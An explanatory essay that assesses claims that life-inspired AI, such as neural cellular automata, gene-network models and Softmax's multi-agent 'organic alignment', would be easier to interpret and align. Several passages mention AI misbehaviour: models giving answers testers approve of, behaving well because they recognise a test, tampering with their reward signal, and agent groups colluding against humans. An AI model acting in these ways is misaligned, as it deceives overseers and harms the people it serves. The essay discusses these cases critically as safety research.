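*ConwayNet* (2026) claims that people can read directly off the grid both the starting state of a classic cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, and the structures that follow from it. It adds that neural networks offer "nothing comparable". This is true in the limited sense that the rules are short and every cell is visible, but people usually have to run a large pattern to find out what it will do.

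Neural cellular automata don't even have simple rules, because their rule is a neural network. The grid where the lizard grows also holds 82,944 numbers at every step, most of them hidden.

*Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of what such numbers do. The paper's automaton has about 9,800 parameters and recognises handwritten digits. Each cell holds 16 numbers: one for the image, ten scores for which digit the cell is part of, and five hidden ones. One hidden channel (the same hidden number across all the cells) responds to edges and another to places where lines cross, even when the digit is half-size. These features are general enough to reuse. Guichard and Nichele trained one automaton only on the digits 0 to 5, then passed its hidden state to a second automaton, which learned all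 ten digits from a few examples of each.

They also conclude that the five channels have highly specialised roles, because the average similarity between pairs of channels is close to zero. This is weaker evidence, since strong positive and negative similarities can average to zero, and two channels can be unrelated without either having an identifiable role. *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) reports that some channels in another digit-reading automaton appear to match general shapes or pick out spots, while others behave chaotically and may represent something more abstract. Labels based on pictures of a channel are guesses until someone disrupts the channel and checks that the expected ability fails.

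Researchers can identify some of the features these automata use, but they have not explained a whole automaton, even at this tiny size. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), who include Levin, write in *On Growth and Form, and Function* that the interpretability of the automata's parameters is still "largely unexplored".

### How readable are language models?

Life-inspired AI would have to be easier to interpret than language models, a few of whose computations researchers have explained in much more detail. The clearest examples come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python coding tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit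 (a set of neurons and other components, with the connections between them) that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers whether it was single or double, and a later part of the model copies that information to the place where the text ends. The model could still do a circuit's task when the researchers disabled every neuron outside that circuit, but it did badly when they disabled only the circuit.

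In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked more broadly how many single weights have a short description that holds across all kinds of text. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A separate language model then proposed a rule for when the weight mattered, for example near words such as "called" and "shouted". To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on new text.

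| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable description about sixfold, but nine in ten of the sparse model's remaining weights still had none. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

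Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge.

Researchers can now extract circuits from ordinary models at larger scale. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) does this in models with over a billion parameters. But it finds that circuits for natural language are more spread out than those for arithmetic, and that large gaps in understanding remain.

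A circuit can also explain less than it first appears to. One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), a small version of GPT-2 uses clearly different circuits for this task depending on the order of the names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants in which neither variant's circuit works for the other. In three models, replacing the people's names with letters was enough to cause this. Conventional AI therefore already has the dependence on context that Dehghani and Levin admire in living things, and this dependence is one reason these models are hard to interpret.

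As with modules, the improvements in readability came from limiting connections and did not need competent parts. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on a life-inspired system, although a neural cellular automaton with 10,000 parameters would be an easy place to start. Researchers could delete each weight in turn and count how many have a function that they can describe and that holds for new images.

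### Explaining a system by its goals

Perhaps people don't need to understand a system's parts to predict and control it. Someone who knows a thermostat is set to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing whether the boiler burns gas or oil, and can change the temperature by turning a dial. Similarly, though less precisely, a flatworm's voltage pattern helps researchers predict and control how many heads the worm will regrow.

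Hartl and colleagues looked for a dial of this kind in a neural cellular automaton that grows a picture of a fish. They kept its 12,416 parameters fixed and trained two small adjustments to them, one for the fish's width and one for its height. Each adjustment takes 320 numbers to describe, or 2.6% of the network's parameter count. After training on five widths and five heights, the adjustments also worked for sizes in between and somewhat beyond. Without further training, they resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher in automata built on the same base network. The adjustments gave impressive control without anyone having to specify what any cell should do.

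But the adjustments alter the rule that every cell follows, which is closer to editing an animal's genes than to changing a setpoint. The flatworm experiments left the genes unchanged. Developers also commonly use the same technique, low-rank adaptation, to adjust large language models, so being adjustable in this way is not a special advantage of life-inspired systems.

Hartl and colleagues also searched for dials in a collection of about 25,000 automata that grow different pictures. They found some for size, but these also changed the brightness, and a dial for drawing style also shrank the picture. The new size dials had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the trained ones, where 1 means identical. The researchers connect this redundancy to polycomputing and see it as useful for evolution. But an engineer who finds one way to control a property still doesn't know what else controls it. Their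 first attempts to find a dial for regeneration failed. Astonishing Labs partly funded the research, and the paper discloses that Levin co-founded the company and owns shares in it.

A description of a system's goal can also leave out differences that matter later. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) studied three automata that grow the familiar lizard. In all three, the finished picture looked still but the numbers behind it kept cycling through tiny changes, although researchers often assume that such systems come to rest. After the researchers erased part of the lizard, the picture always came back, but in two of the automata the numbers sometimes settled into a different cycle. Someone who looked only at the goal would conclude that the system had fully recovered. Kvalsund and Stovold did not test whether the second cycle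 responds differently to the next injury, and they made every cell update at every step, which is simpler than the usual random updating. Still, these automata resemble the flatworms that looked normal but carried an altered voltage pattern.

Some systems of this type do not hold a setpoint. *TextNCA* (2026) describes a neural cellular automaton that processes language. Its hidden state is still changing at the last step of its training schedule, and running it longer can push the state into a region the output layer has not learned to decode. Someone who assumed it would settle on a stable answer would expect extra steps to help.

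The deeper problem is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. A thermostat regulates the temperature at its sensor, which usually matches the room's. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the lamp warms it, the heating stays off and the room goes cold. An observer who thought the goal was to keep the room at 20°C would have predicted the thermostat's behaviour correctly until then, and would have needed to know about the sensor to predict the failure. Similarly, an AI system whose goal is to give correct answers behaves like one whose goal is to give answers its testers will approve of, as long as the testers know which answers are correct.

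Researchers who know how a model works can sometimes predict a failure of this kind. One of the sparse models that Gao and colleagues studied had to close lists in Python, with one bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. Its goal seems obvious, and it did well on ordinary examples. The researchers traced its circuit and found that it judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 40 symbols give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not traced, made the same mistake.

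## What can the tools of neuroscience and psychology reveal about such systems?

Gao and colleagues could predict their model's mistake because they had traced its circuit. Neuroscientists and psychologists rarely know the circuits of the systems they study, so they record activity, remove or stimulate parts, compare how different systems respond to the same inputs, and test behaviour. Researchers can do all of this to an AI system and will always get results, but it is harder to tell whether those results explain anything, because there is usually no known correct explanation to check them against.

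### Testing the tools on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, a simple processor, because engineers already understand how it works. It ran the Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. Other researchers had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A program can use that map to simulate every switch and the voltage on every wire.

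Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they started each one and let it run for ten seconds of game time. They knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder, which sums two numbers and is built from logic gates, which are themselves built from transistors. Most computer science students learn this explanation, and a method that works should lead towards it.

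An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into types, including one that holds information from moment to moment and others that mostly turn "on" signals into "off" signals. These types are real, but listing them doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

Recording the transistors' activity was more misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared each transistor's rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system do. Yet none of the five shown in the paper directly sets brightness. The match probably arose because both their activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms that resembled brain waves,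 but these were by-products of the computation.

The researchers also tried Granger causality, a common way to infer which brain regions influence which. It compares two predictions of a region's activity $Y$, one from the past of $Y$ alone and one that also uses the past of another region, $X$. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the two predictions, the usual score is

$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(e_1)}{\mathrm{var}(e_2)}.$$

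The score is zero if the past of $X$ doesn't help, and about 0.69 if it halves the variance of the error. On the chip, this method correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, which certainly exists. It can also find influences that don't exist. If a clock signal reaches one region slightly before another, the earlier region predicts the later one without affecting it. Jonas and Kording used a version that corrects for the other recorded regions, but no version can correct for a source that nobody recorded.

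Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Two of these tracked the chip's clock, and another tracked whether it was reading from memory or writing to it. This is a success, but the researchers recognised the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals they already knew, which someone studying an unfamiliar system couldn't do.

### Breaking one transistor at a time

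Recording a system's activity cannot show whether the system needs a particular part, so Jonas and Kording broke every transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Transistors form general-purpose circuits such as adders, so the 186 transistors that seem dedicated to particular games are not. A game can fail alone because only that game uses a certain operation while it starts up. If only Donkey Kong had to subtract at that stage, a fault in the subtraction circuit would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. The method of breaking the transistors may also have produced some misleading results. The researchers forced each transistor to stay on, so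 a "broken" one could send a wrong signal to healthy parts, which a missing one would not.

The double dissociation, the usual test for functional modules, can point to modules that don't exist. If one fault stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the two faults form a double dissociation, but the chip has no module for either game. The test's usefulness depends on the choice of tasks. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from breaking transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetical operation. For the same reason, a safety researcher looking for the part of a model responsible for deception would need tasks that differ in whether they involve deception and in as little else as possible.

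### Do living systems suit these tools better?

Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ in ways that could matter. Evolution shaped the brain, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Brain regions are also more specialised than anything in the chip, and a typical neuron has thousands of inputs, while a transistor has three terminals.

A more basic difference is where the behaviour is stored. Donkey Kong is a program in the memory of a game cartridge, and the same transistors run every program, so the game can't be found in the transistors themselves. An animal's learned behaviour is stored largely in the connections among its neurons, and a neural network's in its weights, so removing some of these can remove the behaviour itself. This may be why Saha and colleagues found fairly clean double dissociations in small networks. But the difference is one of degree, because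 a language model does many tasks with the same weights, depending on its prompt, and cells with the same genes do different things depending on their surroundings.

Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves identically every time, and experimenters can observe and change anything in it. In a brain, healthy regions may take over from damaged ones, which makes the effects of damage harder to interpret. They see little reason to think the methods would give more meaningful results on brains.

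Biologists who study gene regulatory networks have had similar trouble. In these networks, genes turn one another up and down through the molecules they produce. In *Gene regulatory networks*, Maizels and Briscoe (2026) observe that single-cell measurements now describe these networks in unprecedented detail, but that the resulting models are increasingly "hairballs" of statistical correlations that don't show what causes what. They recommend building known molecular mechanisms into the models and testing them with more sophisticated interventions.

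A study of one chip running three games can't show how often these methods mislead, and Jonas and Kording are probably too pessimistic about networks that store their behaviour in their connections. But their advice to test a method on a system researchers understand before trusting it on one they don't is sound. For AI, the small sparse models whose circuits Gao and colleagues traced would be a good place to start.

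### Stimulating parts and comparing patterns

Stimulation tests whether activity in a part can change what the system does. Neuroscientists can use light to switch on chosen types of neuron, and the experiments that altered voltages in frog embryos applied the same idea more slowly. In an artificial network, researchers can add a chosen pattern to the activity of one layer and watch the output. An effect shows that the part *can* influence the behaviour, but not that it normally does. Strong stimulation is especially hard to interpret because it can push a system into states it would never reach by itself.

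Researchers can compare how two systems represent pictures by showing both the same set and measuring how much each system's responses differ between each pair of pictures. If a person's brain responds similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a car, and a network does too, the two systems organise these pictures in a similar way. This comparison works even though neurons and artificial units are physically different.

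However, two systems can agree for incidental reasons. If the cat and the dog were on grass and the car was on a road, both systems might be responding to the background. Systems can also organise information in the same way but use it differently, so a humanlike representation of harm doesn't show that a network will avoid causing harm.

### Controls from psychology

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, so they have learned to be suspicious of impressive behaviour. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. It had been responding to small, unintended movements people made when it reached the right number.

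Pfungst's test worked because it separated two explanations that normally predict the same behaviour. Varying the stimuli is a more general way to do this. An animal that has learned to choose the group with more dots may only be choosing the group with more ink, so experimenters sometimes use larger dots in the group with fewer. The sorting experiments that reported delayed gratification needed a similar control, because the apparent retreats disappeared when progress was measured differently.

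Errors can reveal more than correct answers. A child who says "goed" instead of "went" is probably applying a rule for the past tense, since adults don't say "goed". The errors of the model that mistook long nested lists for simple ones were also informative, because they depended on the length of the text, which should have been irrelevant.

Psychologists also distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance. A subject may have the ability and still fail a test of it for some other reason. For example, babies who don't reach for a hidden toy may still look longer when it seems to have vanished, which suggests that they know about the toy but have trouble reaching for it.

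A dispute in 2025 shows why this distinction matters for AI. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to language models that reason step by step, and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, the models had to ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who could be left with whom. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models could not have passed. Another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of disks one at a time. With 15 disks, a full answer lists $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ moves. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they generally succeeded.

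The impossible puzzles were a flaw in the test. The Tower of Hanoi result is less clear, because the program appears in many textbooks and the models may have memorised it. A better control would be a new puzzle that an equally short program can solve but that has no textbook solution. Safety tests need the same care, because a model may fail to do something dangerous only because it misinterpreted the instructions, or behave well because it recognises the test.

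### Can a gene network learn like Pavlov's dog?

Behavioural tests also work on systems without brains. In classical conditioning, a dog hears a bell whenever it gets food, and later salivates at the bell alone. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013) applies this to cells, with heat or a toxic chemical in place of the food, because such stresses change the activity of many genes without any training.

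Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, looked for conditioning in 35 published computer models of networks of genes, proteins and other molecules. Each model consists of equations for how the amounts of the molecules change. The researchers assigned three molecules the roles of food, bell and salivation, and tried every possible assignment. A model with ten molecules has $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$. For each one, the procedure was as follows:

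1. Let the model run undisturbed, and note the highest and lowest level of each molecule.
2. Hold the "food" molecule at 100 times its highest level, or at a hundredth of its lowest. The average level of the response molecule must at least double or halve. The "bell" molecule must have no such effect.
3. Stimulate the food and bell molecules together.
4. Stimulate the bell molecule alone. If the response molecule now reacts, the network has an associative memory.

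The connections in the model stay the same throughout, so the memory must be in the levels of the molecules. For example, a molecule M could act as a switch that turns on when food and bell are both present, and then keeps itself on. The response occurs when food is present, or when the bell and M are both present. The bell does nothing before training because M is off, but after a single pairing M stays on and the bell alone triggers the response. *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli* (Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues, 2025) finds that self-sustaining loops of this kind can hold a memory for a long time, while some loops that counteract a change can erase it.

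Biswas and colleagues tested for four other kinds of memory. The simplest is a response that persists after the stimulus stops, as in a light switch. They found at least one kind in 31 of the 35 models, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four molecules. Of the 30 models with the simplest kind, 12 lost more than half of these memories over much longer periods. Surprisingly, random noise raised the number of memories by about 20% on average.

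Controls like those used in animal research can help show how much of this is learning in the psychologist's sense. The check in step 2 rules out a bell that worked from the start. Another control is to stimulate the food molecule alone and then test the bell. If food alone could turn on M in the example, the bell would work afterwards even though the two had never occurred together. Biswas and colleagues test for this and call it transfer memory. But their definition of associative memory does not exclude networks that also show transfer memory, so some of the "associations" may not depend on the pairing. Animal researchers would also present the two stimuli at separate times to check whether the order matters, since a dog learns best when the bell comes first. These networks received both stimuli at once.

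The size of the stimulus can affect how well a network's performance reflects its competence. Most models formed about as many memories with stimuli of 10 or 50 times the normal level as in the standard test, but four formed at least 50% more. A network that fails the standard test may therefore still learn from a weaker stimulus. It is also unclear whether a living cell would survive such large changes, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may behave differently inside a cell.

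To see whether evolution had favoured memory, the team built 500 random networks with similar numbers of molecules and connections. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological models and survived random rewiring better. But the random networks all used one standard equation for genes, while the biological models used a variety of chemical equations, so the difference might come from the equations rather than evolution. A fairer baseline would shuffle the connections of each biological model and keep its equations. The biological models did worse when the researchers trained two associations at the same time. About half of the random networks kept both in some assignments, but only two of the biological models did. When the researchers trained one association after the other, every network lost both.

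They also looked for habituation, a response that weakens with repetition. They stimulated a molecule six times and required the response to fall by a factor of at least 1.5 each time, so the sixth response could be no more than about 13% of the first. All 27 models they could test met this requirement in at least one assignment. Psychologists distinguish habituation from fatigue by checking whether a different stimulus revives the response, and in 17 of the 27 models, stimulating another molecule did so. But in the paper's illustrated example, the stimulated molecule never returned to its original level, so later stimuli were weaker, which is closer to fatigue.

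Tests of learning in bacteria also need to rule out inherited links between stimuli. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) mentions evidence that *Escherichia coli* links stimuli that usually occur in a fixed order. Warmth might make a bacterium prepare for low oxygen, for example, because both occur when an animal swallows it. A cell could have inherited such a link from its ancestors. Training it on an arbitrary pair of stimuli would show whether it can learn one in its own lifetime.

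### Does learning make a network more of a whole?

In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) trained 29 models of biological networks and tested whether they became more integrated.

Causal emergence means that a description of a system in terms of larger units captures stronger causal relationships than a description of its smallest parts. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists three families of measures. The easiest to work through is effective information,

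$$\mathrm{EI} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the system's current state, which the experimenter sets at random, $Y$ is its next state, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with equal probability, and from D it always stays at D. The next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. Knowing the current state leaves $\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 1.19$ bits of uncertainty, so EI is 0.81. Now treat A, B and C as a single state called "on" and D as "off". On always leads to on, and off to off, so EI is 1 bit. The coarser description has gained 0.19 bits by ignoring the noise among A, B and C.

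Pigozzi and colleagues used a metric from another family, which measures how much better the whole network predicts its own future than its parts do separately. They found that training generally increased it, and they suggest that learning strengthens the network's existence as an agent over and above its parts.

Later work makes the measure harder to interpret. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* describes stimuli that erase a network's memories without changing its connections. The gain in causal emergence remained after the memories were erased. The paper suggests that learning and forgetting may both leave a system more integrated, like a ratchet. After the reset, the network no longer gives the trained response, but it has not returned to its original state. It might relearn the association more easily, though that would need direct testing. The same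 concern applies to removing an unwanted association from an AI.

Causal emergence is also too common to distinguish agents from other systems. *Consilience in Causation* reports it under every measure of causation it tested, especially in systems whose smallest parts were noisy. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) finds it in many simple systems. The system in the four-state example shows it too, although nothing there learns or pursues a goal. An increase in causal emergence after training shows that the network's dynamics have changed, but it would take a separate behavioural test to show that the network had become better at reaching goals.

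The measure also applies to artificial networks. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) describes how researchers have used effective information to track changes in ordinary neural networks during training. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* links emergence to performance in reservoir computers, artificial networks whose internal connections stay fixed while only the output layer learns. In that study, networks wired like a human brain did no better than randomly connected ones, although the paper notes that other researchers have found the opposite.

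### A roadmap for neuroscience in AI safety

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Most involve copying something from the brain, such as its sensory systems or the signals that guide its learning. The proposal on interpretability instead leaves the AI's design unchanged. Researchers would use methods from neuroscience to study how existing AI systems work internally, and use methods developed by AI researchers to study brains.

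The roadmap classes this as "assurance", which means checking that a system works as intended. It treats robustness (coping with unexpected inputs) and specification (giving the system the right goals) as separate problems. So better interpretability could reveal a bad goal, but developers would still need a way to replace it.

Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals by which risks each would reduce and whether it is feasible, and they prefer those that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. They say many of the proposals are still at an early stage and exist mainly in blog posts, white papers and short talks. They are more positive about interpretability, which they count among the few areas where neuroscience has already helped AI safety. They call recent methods promising for understanding and steering complex systems, but consider it speculative to apply them to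 detailed whole-brain simulations.

They also recommend studying a system at three levels, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The microprocessor study had excellent data about the parts but no hypothesis about the procedure. Jonas and Kording note that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Explaining a system only by its setpoints also leaves out the procedure, because it describes only the problem.

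The tools for studying brains have kept improving. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) points to a complete wiring map of the fruit fly's brain and to probes that record thousands of neurons at once. Anthony Zador also worked on the earlier safety roadmap, but this paper, based on a workshop of about 70 researchers and programme managers, is mainly about making AI more capable. Its goals are machines that handle the physical world better, keep learning, and use less energy and data. Progress on interpreting AI has come more from people who study artificial networks directly.

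### Do the tools favour life-inspired AI?

Most of these tools work at least as well on ordinary neural networks. In either kind of system, a researcher can record every number, delete any part, and repeat the experiment from the same starting point. In a life-inspired system, competent parts may make up for a loss, so a tester would have to record the system's behavior both immediately after the damage and after the recovery. Polycomputing would complicate both removal and stimulation.

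Conditioning lets people change a network's behaviour without rewiring it, but this advantage isn't unique to life-inspired systems. A few examples in a prompt can teach a language model a new association while its weights stay fixed, and the association disappears when the prompt does. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* describes gene networks as, in some ways, closer to artificial neural networks than networks of real neurons are. If so, that would help explain why the same methods work on both.

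Behavioural tests suit the claims people make for life-inspired AI, since a psychologist can block a system's usual route to a target and see whether it finds another. But the same test works on a chess program or a language model, and it doesn't show which design is easier to understand. A fairer test would give equally capable life-inspired and conventional systems to researchers who didn't know how either worked, and compare how well they predicted each one's behaviour in new situations.

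## Could AI agents come to share goals the way cells do?

The final claim in the argument for life-inspired AI is that machines made of many agents could learn to share goals, as the cells of a body do, and that this would make them easier to align with people. A flatworm's cells can rebuild its head together, even though no single cell holds a plan of it. Anyone who wants to copy this needs to explain how parts can reach a goal that none of them represents.

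### How a signal can stand in for a goal

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), a preprint posted in July, offers an explanation. A system is under "stress" when it falls short of some condition it has to meet. A signal turns this into local stress for each part. The parts act only to relieve their own stress, but if the signal is good, this relieves the system's stress too. The preprint calls the goal that the whole system then pursues a virtual governor. No part represents this goal, which exists only in the signals among the parts. The acknowledgements include Levin's funder, Astonishing Labs.

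A price condenses the actions of millions of people into one number, so buyers and sellers can respond to a change in it without knowing the cause. After a bad harvest, bread becomes more expensive, so households buy less of it and farmers have a reason to plant more wheat.

The name "virtual governor" comes from electrical power grids. All the generators on a grid spin in step, and in much of the world they should produce a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Each generator responds to the fall by producing more power.

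Suppose a grid has two generators, which add $k_1 = 400$ and $k_2 = 200$ megawatts for every hertz that the frequency drops. If demand rises by $\Delta P$, the frequency falls until the extra supply matches it:

$$(k_1 + k_2)\,\Delta f = \Delta P.$$

When demand rises by 60 megawatts, the frequency falls by $60/600 = 0.1$ Hz. The first generator adds 40 megawatts and the second adds 20, although neither has information about total demand or the other generator. If the second generator fails to respond, the frequency falls by $60/400 = 0.15$ Hz instead, and the first adds all 60 megawatts if it has the capacity.

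But engineers chose the generators' shared goal of 50 Hz, and how strongly each machine responds. Control of the grid is also partly centralised, even though it is a favourite example of decentralised control. The local response stops the frequency falling but leaves it at 49.9 Hz, and real grids usually rely on a slower correction from a control centre to get back to 50 Hz.

The mechanism also fails if the signal leaves something out. A factory that dumps waste in a river lowers its own costs and raises everyone else's, because the price of its goods doesn't include the damage. A pollution tax corrects the price. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* recommends this way of steering in general, with people reshaping the signals and letting the parts respond. For AI agents, this would move the alignment problem into the design of the signal. The agents would have no reason to protect anything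 the signal omitted, and an agent clever enough to tamper with the signal could relieve its own stress without helping anyone.

### Is it the only way?

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* also makes a much stronger claim, that this mechanism is "the only way alignment can occur" in decentralised systems whose parts don't represent the system's goals. It argues that parts which receive no signal of a system-wide shortfall would behave the same with or without one, so they could correct it only by luck.

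A building with a hundred rooms, each with its own heater and thermostat, is a counterexample. After a cold night, the building's average temperature returns to 20°C, although no thermostat receives any information about the building as a whole. A defender could answer that each room's temperature carries a little of that information, but then nearly anything that corrects itself would have a virtual governor, and the claim would be true by definition. The preprint's own examples stretch the term even further. They include the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere, which has no target and corrects nothing, and a kind of definition used in pure mathematics.

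The claim also excludes many of the AI systems that matter most. Agents built on language models can read a description of their team's goal and discuss how to reach it, so they represent the goal. The preprint nevertheless concludes that the question of whom AI systems will be aligned to is "always answered by a virtual governor". That conclusion doesn't follow from an argument about parts that don't represent the goal. The preprint accepts that nobody yet knows how to predict what such a governor would value.

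The preprint supports this claim with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Under the preprint's interpretation, a group is certain to have consistent preferences only if a single ordering, called a dictator, determines them. Any decentralised system that reliably pursues a goal would then need a virtual governor to act as its dictator.

Arrow's theorem is about rules for combining rankings. Here is the difficulty it addresses, with three voters and three options:

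| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the voters prefer.
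- It ranks one option above another if every voter does.
- Its ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, someone whose preferences always prevail.

This doesn't support the idea of a virtual governor. Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, whereas a virtual governor is by definition none of the parts. A rule can also avoid having a dictator by giving up a different condition. If each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, then A, B and C get three points each. This three-way tie is consistent and follows nobody's ranking, but under this rule the order of A and B can depend on where voters place C. The theorem doesn't cover prices, because they reflect how much people will pay and not just the order of their preferences.

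Virtual governors usefully describe one way to coordinate parts. The best evidence for them still comes from the flatworm experiments, in which changing the signal changed what the cells built.

### Softmax's plan

Unlike generators on a grid, the agents that the company Softmax wants to build would take on the goal of the whole as their own. Softmax calls this organic alignment. Its founders are Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was very briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI; David Bloomin, who built infrastructure at Google, Facebook and Asana; and Adam Goldstein, who came from Levin's laboratory and worked on the self-sorting lists. Softmax's *Who we are* now lists Goldstein as a board member and "Founder Emeritus". In an interview quoted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment*, Shear describes peers who "find their role in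 a greater whole" while each keeps an individual identity.

Softmax's *Align to flourish* uses the body as its main example. Liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share the more basic goal of keeping the organism flourishing. Softmax contrasts this organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It regards hierarchical alignment as a trap that works best when the AI is weak and gets worse as the AI gets stronger, because a smarter subordinate is more likely to face a person or rule that is wrong. Organically aligned agents would keep learning what the group needs, so smarter agents could align themselves better.

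This is partly right, since fixed rules do fail in cases nobody foresaw. But as with the swindler who understands other people's values, being smarter makes an agent better at staying aligned only if it already wants to, and training is supposed to make it want to. The contrast with hierarchy is also overstated, since the people in charge of an AI can notice a bad rule and change it.

Softmax plans to start by using reinforcement learning to train small groups of agents in simple game-like worlds. Once a group cooperated well, Softmax would treat it as a single larger agent and train several of these together at the next level. It would repeat the cycle until the agents could reach organic alignment with humans. Softmax hopes to develop a mathematical theory of alignment along the way, and compares this to learning to build skyscrapers, which take theory, whereas builders can put up an impressive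 house by intuition.

Learning in groups is hard because every agent's partners are learning too. For example, two robots that keep colliding in a doorway might both learn to wait, so neither gets through. If both then learn to go first, they collide again. Each robot adapts sensibly to what the other was doing, but by then the other has changed.

The plan has two weak steps. First, a group that cooperates internally may still compete with other groups, as football teams do, so it is unclear why larger agents would align as their members did. Second, humans would join only at the end. Softmax addresses this by claiming that the AIs which remain aligned with humans will be the same sorts that remain aligned with other AIs. But the members of a price-fixing cartel also stay aligned with each other, at their customers' expense. Softmax could test its claim by scoring each agent as a teammate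 of other AIs and as a teammate of humans, then checking whether the two scores correlate. The test should include games in which the AIs could gain by cooperating against the humans.

### What Softmax has produced so far

Softmax has built the beginnings of such a test. *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes games that measure how good a teammate an agent is by assigning agents to teams at random. Suppose teams with a certain agent average 12 points and teams without it average 9. Over enough games, its teammates are on average no better than anyone else's, so the agent probably accounts for the difference.

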